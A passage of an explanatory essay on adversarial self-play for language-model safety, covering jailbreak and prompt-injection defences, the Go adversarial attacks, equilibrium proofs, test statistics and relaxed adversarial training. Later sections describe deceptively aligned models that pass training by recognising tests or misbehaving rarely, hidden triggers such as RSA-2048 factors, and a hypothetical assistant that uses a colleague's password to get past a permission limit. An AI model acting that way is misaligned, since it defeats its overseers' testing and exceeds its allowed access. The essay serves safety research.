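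Language models are far more complicated than this example, so we can't tell from the table whether Self-RedTeam, which updates both roles at once, should switch to taking turns as MAGIC does. But the example does show that the two sides can circle even without noise, a faulty referee or a mistake by either player.

### Winning every match without improving

Rock-paper-scissors shows how cycling can look like progress. Suppose a program trains each new version of a player to beat the previous one. The first version plays rock, the second paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version always beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first and loses to the second.

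*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a player who beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones. If $u(a,b)$ is the payoff to strategy $a$ against strategy $b$, then *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a transitive game as one in which

$$u(a,b) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ u(b,c) > 0 \ \text{ always imply } \ u(a,c) > 0$$

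Red teaming would break this rule if, for example, training a defender against role-play attacks made it worse at resisting translated ones, and training it against translated attacks made it worse at resisting role-play. An attacker could then alternate between the two forever. The contests OpenAI ran between saved attackers and defenders for GPT-Red can detect such a cycle, and they showed little sign of one.

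### When the average settles

Over each cycle of three versions, the rock-paper-scissors player uses each move equally often, which is the equilibrium strategy. No opponent can therefore expect to beat the average of the versions, even though each version alone is easy to beat.

This holds more generally in zero-sum games if both players have low regret. A player's regret is how much better it would have done, on average per round, by always playing the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Suppose the attacker's average payoff is $v$ and neither player's regret exceeds $\varepsilon$. Then the attacker can't earn more than $v + \varepsilon$ against the defender's average play, and the defender can't hold the attacker's average play to less than $v - \varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ falls to zero, the two averages approach an equilibrium.

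The players' current strategies can still cycle forever. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied a broad family of low-regret learners in zero-sum games in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017). They proved that when the equilibrium mixes all the available options, play almost always returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice. We should not expect red teaming to meet that condition, because an attacker with only one tactic would be easy to defend against.

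A developer could use the average by saving many defenders and choosing one at random for each conversation, but in practice developers release one model. Averaging the weights of several models, as AdvGame does with recent versions, differs from choosing one at random, because a model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. The theory therefore doesn't explain why averaging helped AdvGame.

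The guarantee also depends on opposed rewards, which AdvGame doesn't have. Without them, low regret ensures only a weaker kind of equilibrium, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues note can consist entirely of strategies that are always worse than some alternative. Finally, the payoffs have to stay fixed. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that average strategies can fail to reach the equilibrium when the payoffs change in a repeating pattern. The payoffs also change when the referee keeps learning, as in TriPlay-RL, so the standard result doesn't cover that case.

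### What goes wrong in language models

Rewarding success leads directly to mode collapse. Suppose an attacker starts out using two tactics equally often, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50%, and each update multiplies a tactic's weight by $e$ raised to its success rate. After 50 updates, the attacker uses the better tactic 148 times as often as the other. The defender then gets almost no practice against the weaker tactic, which still works half the time.

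A limit on drift from the starting model counters this. If training subtracts $\beta$ times the drift from the reward, the attacker's best strategy uses each tactic $a$ in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(a)$ is how often the starting model used it and $r(a)$ is its success rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better tactic in the example ends up only 2.7 times as common as the other, however long training lasts. With $\beta = 0.01$, it becomes 22,000 times as common. But a strong limit also hides rare attacks. Suppose the starting model would try a certain tactic once in a million prompts, and that tactic always works while everything else fails. Its share rises to about 2% with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 0.015% with $\beta = 0.2$.

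Diversity rewards make a tactic less valuable as it becomes more common. For example, if a success scores 1, a tactic that works 50% of the time and earns a novelty bonus of 0.2 is worth more than a familiar one that works 60% of the time. Once the attacker has used the new tactic enough, its bonus shrinks and a third tactic becomes worth trying. Diversity rewards helped in the game that Zheng and colleagues designed. However, an attacker can also collect the bonus by rewording an old tactic in ways that the novelty measure counts as new.

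Training against a population of opponents, like GPT-Red's several defenders, discourages reliance on a single trick. It can also prevent cycling if the population includes past opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a new player who faces an equal mix of rock and paper scores 0.5 on average by playing paper, 0 by playing scissors and −0.5 by playing rock. It therefore keeps playing paper, whereas a player trained only against the latest version would switch to scissors. As past versions accumulate, each new one changes the mix less, and the mix approaches equal shares of the three moves.

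Training against past opponents also prevents forgetting. Saving old prompts, as *Be Your Own Red Teamer* does, takes fewer resources than saving old attackers, but saved prompts can't adapt when the defender changes. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a memory of past attacks outside the model. A small defence model looks up the two past attacks most similar to the user's prompt and writes a short safety instruction to place before that prompt. Developers can add new attacks to the memory without retraining anything.

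Training can also stall because one side is too strong. GRPO, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues use, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If all the attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. For an attacker that wins with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts all end the same way is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

This is under 1% when the sides are evenly matched, but 92% when the attacker wins either 1% or 99% of the time. A weak attacker also makes the defence look better than it is. In a 30-round test by Shen and colleagues, a deliberately minimal defence scored 100% without blocking anything, because the model behind it refused all 30 attacks unaided.

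Blanket refusal is a risk for separate defence models too. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs could learn to write the same refusal instruction for every prompt, so they added harmless tasks on which it earns reward only if the main model answers correctly. These tasks are school mathematics problems, which teach the defence model not to interfere with ordinary work, but not how to tell a dangerous question from one that merely sounds dangerous. The suspicious-looking harmless prompts in Self-RedTeam are better suited to teaching that distinction.

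### What happened in Go

The most carefully measured arms race between attackers and defenders is in the game of Go. Go should favour the defender because the rules allow few moves, a program can determine the winner, and the best programs play far better than any person. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but couldn't see the network's weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the full program, so training started with an early version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. Training moved on to stronger versions whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold.

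The first attacker got KataGo to end the game early by passing, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack completely. The team then repeated the training against the restricted program and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

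This attacker plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so even a superhuman program can be part of a rock-paper-scissors cycle. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, so the weakness wasn't limited to obscure sequences of moves.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of alternating attack and retraining. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was to blame. The table combines results from both papers. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search before a move, and more visits make it stronger:

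| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
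| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, each defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers with a modest amount of search, probably because its training data still included games from every round. The attackers also generally beat earlier defenders. Both sides therefore made progress, and forgetting or cycling does not explain why the final defender was still exploitable. It had learned to resist particular rings without learning what they had in common, although people find the variations equally easy to handle.

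The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, which made those defenders look robust. But the ninth attacker beat all of those defenders, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. A developer who stopped after round eight would have overestimated how robust the defenders were.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost always lost once the defender searched 4,096 positions, and stopping any one fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. Like Wang and colleagues before them, they also suggest training against populations of opponents, though neither team tested this.

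The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a player whose only opponent is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way may never explore the positions that both misjudge. If they are right, the concern also applies to Self-RedTeam and other methods in which one model plays both sides. However, the attackers in these methods start from a wide range of human-written requests, whereas KataGo originally had to discover its weaknesses from ordinary games.

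### Whether computing power favours attack or defence

FAR AI, a non-profit whose researchers worked on both Go studies, has measured how attack and defence improve with more computing power. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained models of up to about 12 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. The main attacks added a short string of text to make a model give the wrong label. In each round of defence, the team generated 200 new attacks, added them to a pool of all earlier ones, and retrained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples.

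On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. The team then examined how much more compute an attacker needs to keep its success rate at 2% as the defender uses more. If the attacker's compute grows as the defender's compute raised to the power $s$, doubling the defender's compute multiplies the amount the attacker needs by $2^s$. The two sides are evenly matched when $s = 1$. For every model size tested, $s$ was below 1, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender that used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

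Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if that trend continues. This is a long extrapolation from small classifiers. Larger models also resisted the attack better when its string appeared near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. A defender's gains can therefore disappear when the attacker changes the attack in a way that training didn't cover.

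*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of human-readable attack on chatbots, using more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target's score on a general knowledge test exceeded the attacker's. Human red teamers may therefore find fewer flaws as models improve. For self-play, the result suggests that the attacker should be about as capable as the defender, which happens automatically when one model plays both roles.

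But Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals without training the models to attack. Training a model to attack can make up for a large gap in general ability. The Go attacker beat KataGo although it played worse than an amateur, and the small model that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded in most of its attempts against GPT-5.6 Luna.

The cost of an attack also depends heavily on its type. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation it took to make a model comply with half of a set of harmful requests, within ten attempts at each. The table gives the average per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations:

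| Target | Greedy coordinate gradient | PAIR | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Never reached half | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while the template attack needed less than three times as much. Some of that increase comes from the compute needed to run a larger model. An attacker can choose whichever working method needs the least compute, so the template figures are a better guide to practical security.

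Extra safety training somewhat increased the computation needed for the two less demanding attacks on Qwen3-4B, but it also allowed the gradient attack to succeed on more than half the requests for the first time. Later training can weaken a defence too. Among the versions of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, the one trained only to imitate good answers resisted attacks best. Two further stages of training roughly halved the computation that template attacks needed to succeed on half the requests. A developer who hardens a model through self-play and then trains it further for other purposes would therefore need to test it again.

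## What an equilibrium would guarantee, and what testing can show

Training may never reach an equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version of their game, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. They therefore describe the end point of their training as "a fully secure LLM". No test could support a claim about every possible prompt, so the proof's assumptions matter.

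### The proof

In the simplified game, the attacker picks a prompt, the defender answers it, and the referee scores the answer from −1 to 1. An unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and other safe answers score 0 or more, depending on quality. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. Let $V$ be the average score when both play their equilibrium strategies.

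1. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, whatever the attacker did. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching to that strategy, so $V$ is at least 0.
2. The attacker could send one prompt, $y$, every time. The average would then be the defender's score on $y$. At equilibrium the attacker can't lower the average by switching, so the score on $y$ is at least $V$.
3. Every prompt therefore scores at least 0. An unsafe answer would score −1, so the defender's answer to every prompt is safe.

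In symbols, for every prompt $y$,

$$r\big(y, \pi_D^*(y)\big) \;\ge\; V \;\ge\; 0$$

where $\pi_D^*$ is the defender's equilibrium strategy. The attacker doesn't have to send a prompt for this result to cover it, as long as it could send the prompt and would gain if the answer were unsafe.

The same argument applies to other fallback strategies. If the defender has some strategy that scores at least $b$ on every prompt, then it also scores at least $b$ on every prompt at equilibrium. Even a weak model can refuse every prompt, which gives $b = 0$.

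However, a model that refuses everything can be at equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always asks how to build a bomb, and no answer scores better than a refusal. The defender can't gain by changing its answers to other questions, because nobody asks them. The attacker can't gain by changing its prompts, because every prompt scores 0 against a defender that always refuses. The theorem therefore guarantees safety but not usefulness, which is one reason Liu and colleagues added other rewards to the game they used for training.

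### When the defender samples its answers

The proof assumes each prompt has one answer. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. Step 2 then limits only the average score on each prompt. If the answers to a prompt score +1 half the time and −1 half the time, their average is 0, which satisfies the bound.

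This can happen at equilibrium, but only on prompts that the attacker never sends. On a prompt the attacker does send, the defender would gain by replacing its harmful answers with refusals. Suppose again that the attacker always asks about bombs and the defender always refuses. Suppose also that, if asked about cleaning products, the defender would give excellent advice half the time and explain how to make a poisonous gas the other half. This is an equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by switching to the cleaning question, where its average score would also be 0, and the defender gains nothing by changing its answers to a question that never comes up.

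If the best safe answer to a prompt scores $m$, the bound limits the share $p$ of harmful answers to that prompt:

$$-p + (1-p)\,m \ge 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{m}{1+m}$$

When nothing beats a refusal, $m$ is 0 and the defender can never give a harmful answer. Up to 9% of answers can be harmful when $m$ is 0.1, and up to 50% when $m$ is 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest where a good answer is possible. A developer could tighten it by penalizing harmful answers more heavily. If a harmful answer scored −99, the limit for $m = 1$ would fall from 50% to 1%. But answering would then beat refusing only if the defender was at least 99% likely to answer safely, which would encourage over-refusal.

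*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* describes a different kind of equilibrium for AdvGame. Both players are penalized for drifting from their starting models, so the attacker never completely stops using any prompt its starting model could write, and the defender can't neglect those prompts. But the penalty also means the defender never completely stops giving any answer its own starting model could give.

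Suppose a harmful answer gets a reward 1 lower than a safe one, and the penalty's strength is 0.1, as in AdvGame. At equilibrium, the odds of the harmful answer are lower than at the start by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A prompt that drew a harmful answer 99% of the time at the start would still draw one about 0.4% of the time. The argument also assumes that the defender can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. A neural network can't do this, because the same weights produce all its answers.

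### What the premises leave out

In the proof, "safe" means the referee scored the answer as safe. If the referee misses a kind of harm, as MART's reward model apparently did, the defender can still cause that harm at equilibrium.

Step 2 also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt any number of times. But Self-RedTeam's attacker has to rewrite a seed, and it loses reward if it turns a harmless seed into a harmful prompt. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat such extra rewards as rules about which strategies the players may use. Both players must follow the format, the attacker must still be able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Since these rules leave the scores unchanged, Liu and colleagues conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the restricted game.

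The proof seems incomplete, because the rules forbid both strategies it relies on. A defender that refuses everything breaks the rule against refusing harmless requests, so step 1 needs another fallback. The natural replacement is a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one. But the training is supposed to show whether a real model can do this.

Likewise, an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt can't stay faithful to the harmless seeds. We can repair step 2 by letting the attacker change its prompt for one seed at a time, but the guarantee then covers only faithful rewrites of the seeds. It doesn't cover requests on subjects missing from the seeds, or attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

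The rewards used in training cause another problem. With both parts of the reward set to 1, a harmful answer to a prompt that the referee classes as harmless loses 1 for harm and gains 1 for not refusing, so a total score of 0 no longer shows that an answer is safe. A model capable of perfect play could score 2 on every prompt, so at equilibrium it would have to give the right answer every time. If we know only that the model can refuse everything, $b$ is still 0, and harmful answers to prompts classed as harmless satisfy the bound.

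Training also enforces the rules only through rewards and penalties. Liu and colleagues cite a standard result that large enough penalties bring the players close to the equilibrium of the game with strictly enforced rules. They don't calculate how large the penalties need to be or how close the players get.

### Almost at equilibrium

No real training run reaches an exact equilibrium, so suppose instead that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy. If the defender switched to refusing everything, it would score 0. That can be at most $\varepsilon$ better than its current average, so $V \ge -\varepsilon$. If the attacker switched to sending only the prompt $y$, it could lower the average by at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore

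$$r\big(y, \pi_D(y)\big) \;\ge\; V - \varepsilon \;\ge\; -2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no prompt can score below −0.02. If no answer to a prompt scores higher than a refusal, at most 2% of the answers to that prompt can be harmful.

Nobody knows how to measure $\varepsilon$. To show that the attacker can't gain more than 0.01, a developer would have to know the defender's score on its worst prompt, and finding that prompt was the original problem. Failing to find such a prompt doesn't show that $\varepsilon$ is small. In Go, several defenders looked robust because the attackers had got stuck, until a better attacker beat them all. But a single prompt that reliably draws a harmful answer shows that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. The bound is then −1 or lower, which guarantees nothing because the lowest possible score is −1.

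The bound is even weaker when a program chooses the seeds, because the attacker can use a new trick only when a suitable seed comes up. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely seeds, and 100 of them have a jailbreak that always works but the attacker hasn't found. Finding all 100 would lower the average score by only about 0.01. The players could therefore be within about 0.01 of equilibrium even though the defender has no protection against jailbreaks that exist for 1% of the seeds.

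Self-RedTeam's own results show how far training can stop from the goal. By the end, the defender gave harmless answers to nearly all of its training opponent's prompts. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had moved close to the safe equilibrium. But they also attacked the finished models with PAIR and with AutoDAN, another automated search:

| Attack success rate | PAIR, before | PAIR, after | AutoDAN, before | AutoDAN, after |
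|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% | 14.8% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% | 18.5% | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% | 10.8% | 17.0% | 10.5% |

A different classifier judged these attacks, which may explain some of the gap between the near-perfect training results and those in the table. Even so, the training attacker clearly missed many prompts that would have worked.

### What a clean test shows

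If the theorem can't certify a real model, developers have to rely on tests. Suppose a defender fails on a share $p$ of an attacker's prompts. The chance that it survives $n$ independent prompts without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

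If a defender survives 300 attacks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the defender would have had less than a 5% chance of surviving all 300. The bound falls to about 0.1% after 3,000 attacks without a failure, and to about one in a million after three million.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but automated attacks often aren't. Suppose a test contains 1,000 prompts made up of 20 tricks with 50 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a trick succeed or fail together. The test then has only 20 independent trials, which raises the bound from 0.3% to about 14%.

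The bound also applies only to prompts sampled the same way as the test prompts. Suppose an attacker uses a trick once in 10,000 prompts, and it always works. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 74% chance of missing it. If it does, the developer would correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%, but anyone who used only that trick would succeed every time.

Real tests can disagree this much. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 system card in August 2026. In its tests of indirect injections, 3.77% of attacks succeeded against the Sol version and 2.94% against Luna, which made Luna look slightly safer. But the small attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded far more often against Luna than against Sol. The scenarios and the models' reasoning settings also differed, but OpenAI's figure clearly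 did not indicate how Luna would do against another attacker.

### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate per attempt can also hide a high risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 3.8% chance of success, roughly Sol's rate in OpenAI's tests, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1 - (1-0.038)^{10} \approx 32\%$$

The chance passes 50% at the 18th attempt and 95% at the 78th.

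But 3.8% could also be an average of easy and hard scenarios. In the extreme case, attacks always work in 3.8% of scenarios and never work in the rest, so nine more attempts add nothing. If instead a tenth of scenarios fall to 38% of attempts and the others never do, the average is still 3.8%, and ten attempts succeed in about 10% of scenarios. Yin and colleagues measured success over both one and ten attempts, so we can compare their results with what independence would predict:

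| GPT-5.6 version | One attempt | Ten attempts, if independent | Ten attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 69.6% | Over 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Terra | 18.3% | 87% | 45.0% |
| Sol | 2.9% | 25% | 7.3% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the risk for all three models, and by a factor of more than three for Sol. So 32% is best read as an upper limit for an attacker that simply tries again. An attacker that learns from its failures, like the one Wallace and colleagues tested, could exceed that limit.

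### Twelve defences against attackers that adapt

The strongest evidence that published tests mislead comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, gave the attackers plenty of computing power and checked the successes by hand:

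| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's real request in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction chosen by an automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to derail harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
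| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The attacks that came with the benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. These figures were accurate for known attacks but almost useless for predicting how each defence would handle an attack designed specifically against it.

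The result also depended on how long the attacker trained. Against Data Sentinel, the learning attacker failed almost completely at first. Midway through training it found a few prompts that partly worked, and then it improved rapidly. A tester with a smaller budget would have stopped too early and reported that the defence was strong.

More than 500 people took part in the study's online competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where Nasr and colleagues could compare the competitors with an automated search, the competitors succeeded 100% of the time and the search 69%. The human figure counts a challenge as beaten if anyone beat it, so a typical competitor may not have been better than the search. But a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed weaknesses that people found.

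GPT-Red, on which Nasr also worked, has since reversed the ranking in at least one setting, OpenAI's rebuilt version of the 2025 competition. The two studies used different defenders and scenarios, and may have counted human success differently. They don't show that developers can do without human testers.

None of the 12 defences came from self-play between language models, so the study doesn't show that Self-RedTeam or AdvGame would fail as badly. It supports them in one respect, because Nasr and colleagues argue that training on attacks prepared in advance doesn't generalise. They note that in image recognition, only training that generates new attacks as it goes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. But Data Sentinel's detector was trained for a worst-case attacker, using a min-max objective like the one in self-play, and still failed in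 every case.

The study also sets a standard that most tests of self-play defenders don't meet. Nasr and colleagues consider it insufficient to run general-purpose attacks such as TAP or greedy coordinate gradient on a small budget. AdvGame and MAGIC relied largely on such attacks, so their low attack success rates are weak evidence that the defenders would withstand an attacker who studies the defence. In Nasr and colleagues' view, even a much more thorough test could only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

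### What it is worth to make attacks harder

Proponents of adversarial training can reply that Nasr and colleagues asked whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. A defence that eventually fails may still make an attacker work much harder, and training against an adversary does seem to have this effect. It doubled the time Redwood's contractors needed to find a failure, and it halved PAIR's success rate against two of the three Qwen models above. In OpenAI's experiments, defenders were also more robust when they trained against attackers that learned during training than when they trained against frozen ones.

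Small differences in the success rate can greatly change the number of attempts an attacker needs. In the 2025 competition on indirect injections, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 8 of them for an even chance of succeeding at least once against the weakest model, and about 138 against the strongest. A developer is much more likely to notice someone who makes 138 attempts than 8, and can then slow down or close the account.

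Many real systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, and Nasr and colleagues accept this as a legitimate kind of security. But they don't think a defence deserves the same trust if a cluster of ordinary chips can overcome it in a day. An attacker may also have to do that computation only once, because a working prompt can be reused or shared.

How much the extra effort helps therefore depends on how the attack reaches the model. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has to send each attempt through an account that the developer controls, but an injection hidden in a web page can reach every agent that visits. If 10,000 agents read the page and the injection works 0.5% of the time, it hijacks about 50 of them without further effort from the attacker, and the accounts involved belong to the victims.

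## Failures that an adversary's prompts may not reveal

Every round of adversarial self-play begins with an attacker trying to make the defender fail. But a model can also fail when nobody is misleading it, because training has given it an aim that its developers didn't intend. Suppose an AI office assistant ignores every instruction hidden in the emails it reads, but when it lacks permission to open a folder, it searches the computer for a colleague's password and uses it. More practice at resisting tricks wouldn't have prevented this, because nobody tricked the assistant.

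Self-play can improve a model's aims only where bad aims lead to bad answers on the attacker's prompts. A better referee doesn't remove this limit. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether we would like a model that pursued the goal that training rewards. Inner alignment is about whether training produces a model that pursues that goal. A perfect referee would settle outer alignment, at least for the situations in the game, but not inner alignment.

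### Passing every round

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training to protect some other aim, which training would change if the model pursued it openly. The model waits to pursue that aim until it seems to be outside training. Such a model would resist jailbreaks and prompt injections as firmly as an honest one, because giving in would reduce its reward.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of test prompts, never mistakes real use for a test, and misbehaves only in 1% of the situations it takes for real. Developers would measure a failure rate of 0.01%, while the rate after release would be 1%. If they trained on the failures they found, the measured rate would fall to zero whether the model stopped misbehaving or got better at recognising tests.

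A model that can't tell a test from real use could still get through by misbehaving very rarely. Suppose it faces $n$ rounds of training and then $m$ uses after release, and behaves well with probability $q$ each time. Its chance of passing every round and then misbehaving at least once is $q^n(1-q^m)$. This is highest when $q^m = n/(n+m)$. A model that used the best $q$ and passed would therefore misbehave after release with probability

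$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

which is the result in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. With a million training rounds and 200 million uses, the model would pass every round 97% of the time and then be 99.5% likely to misbehave at some point. If the developer allowed only 1,000 uses, the chance of misbehaviour after release would be 0.1%, and the model would fail at least one training round 63% of the time. Testing therefore gives real protection against a model that can't recognise tests, as long as there is much more testing than use. That is hardly ever true of a popular chatbot.

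### Triggers an attacker can't write

Christiano gave an example of a failure that no amount of ordinary adversarial training would find. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes, which nobody has published. Checking a proposed pair of primes takes one multiplication, but finding the pair is far beyond today's computers. If a model misbehaved only when its input contained the two primes, it would pass every round of training, because the attacker couldn't write a prompt that included them. If someone publishes the primes one day, anybody could trigger the misbehavior by pasting them into a prompt.

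The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives two more examples, the year being 2030 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. An attacker can type "2030", but a model might instead check for real news from that year, which the attacker can't write. The Riemann hypothesis may have no proof, so an input that triggers the failure may not exist.

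These examples are artificial. A more plausible trigger would be good evidence that nobody is monitoring the model. An attacker can claim this in a prompt, but a capable model could check the claim against everything else it can see. There may also be no trigger to find during training, because a model could form a hidden plan only later, when it has more time to think or learns something new about its situation.

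The equilibrium proof covers hidden triggers only by assuming that the attacker can send any prompt, including prompts that nobody knows how to write.

### Describing the situation instead

Christiano's solution was to make the attacker's job easier. In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker doesn't have to produce an input. It describes one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges how the model would behave if it met such an input. Hubinger developed the idea into a training procedure:

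1. The overseer is a person who can consult the model, so that the overseer knows at least as much as the model does.
2. The attacker, which has the same help, looks for the description on which the model seems most likely to behave unacceptably.
3. The overseer estimates how likely such a situation is after release, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it happens.
4. Training penalises the model by the product of the two estimates.

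If $\alpha$ is the description and $x$ an input that the model meets after release, the penalty is

$$P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(\text{unacceptable behaviour on } x \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

"Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here that excludes honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful. The standard needs to be narrow because the model has to meet it in every situation the attacker can describe, and it would have no hope of being perfectly helpful in all of them.

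Weighting the penalty by the probability that the described situation occurs keeps the attacker from cheating. The attacker could describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and any model would fail on those by definition. Christiano wanted to forbid such descriptions. In Hubinger's version the overseer can allow them, because a safe model is very unlikely to meet an input that fits. But the same weighting shrinks the penalty for rare but real triggers. If one conversation in a billion contained the factors of RSA-2048, a model that always misbehaved on seeing them would add only a billionth to the penalty. Hubinger notes that the penalty could also account for how bad the behaviour is, and for rare catastrophes it would probably have to.

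### What the overseer has to see

The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write, so it has to work out the model's behaviour from the inside. This makes the method depend on interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal computations do. Hubinger lists four things that would help:

- what the model knows about the world, including knowledge that never appears in its answers;
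- which conditions its decisions depend on most, such as whether it seems to be in training;
- what it would do in situations that nobody can produce;
- what it is aiming for, if it works by searching for ways to reach a goal.

The overseer doubts the model until it understands it well enough to know it would have noticed a problem. This makes a bad model fairly easy to reject, since the attacker only has to point to a failure the overseer can't rule out, but it also makes it hard for a good model to pass. Developers have to find a model that is safe, useful and understandable enough for the overseer to confirm its safety. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, and if no such model exists, the method has little chance of working.

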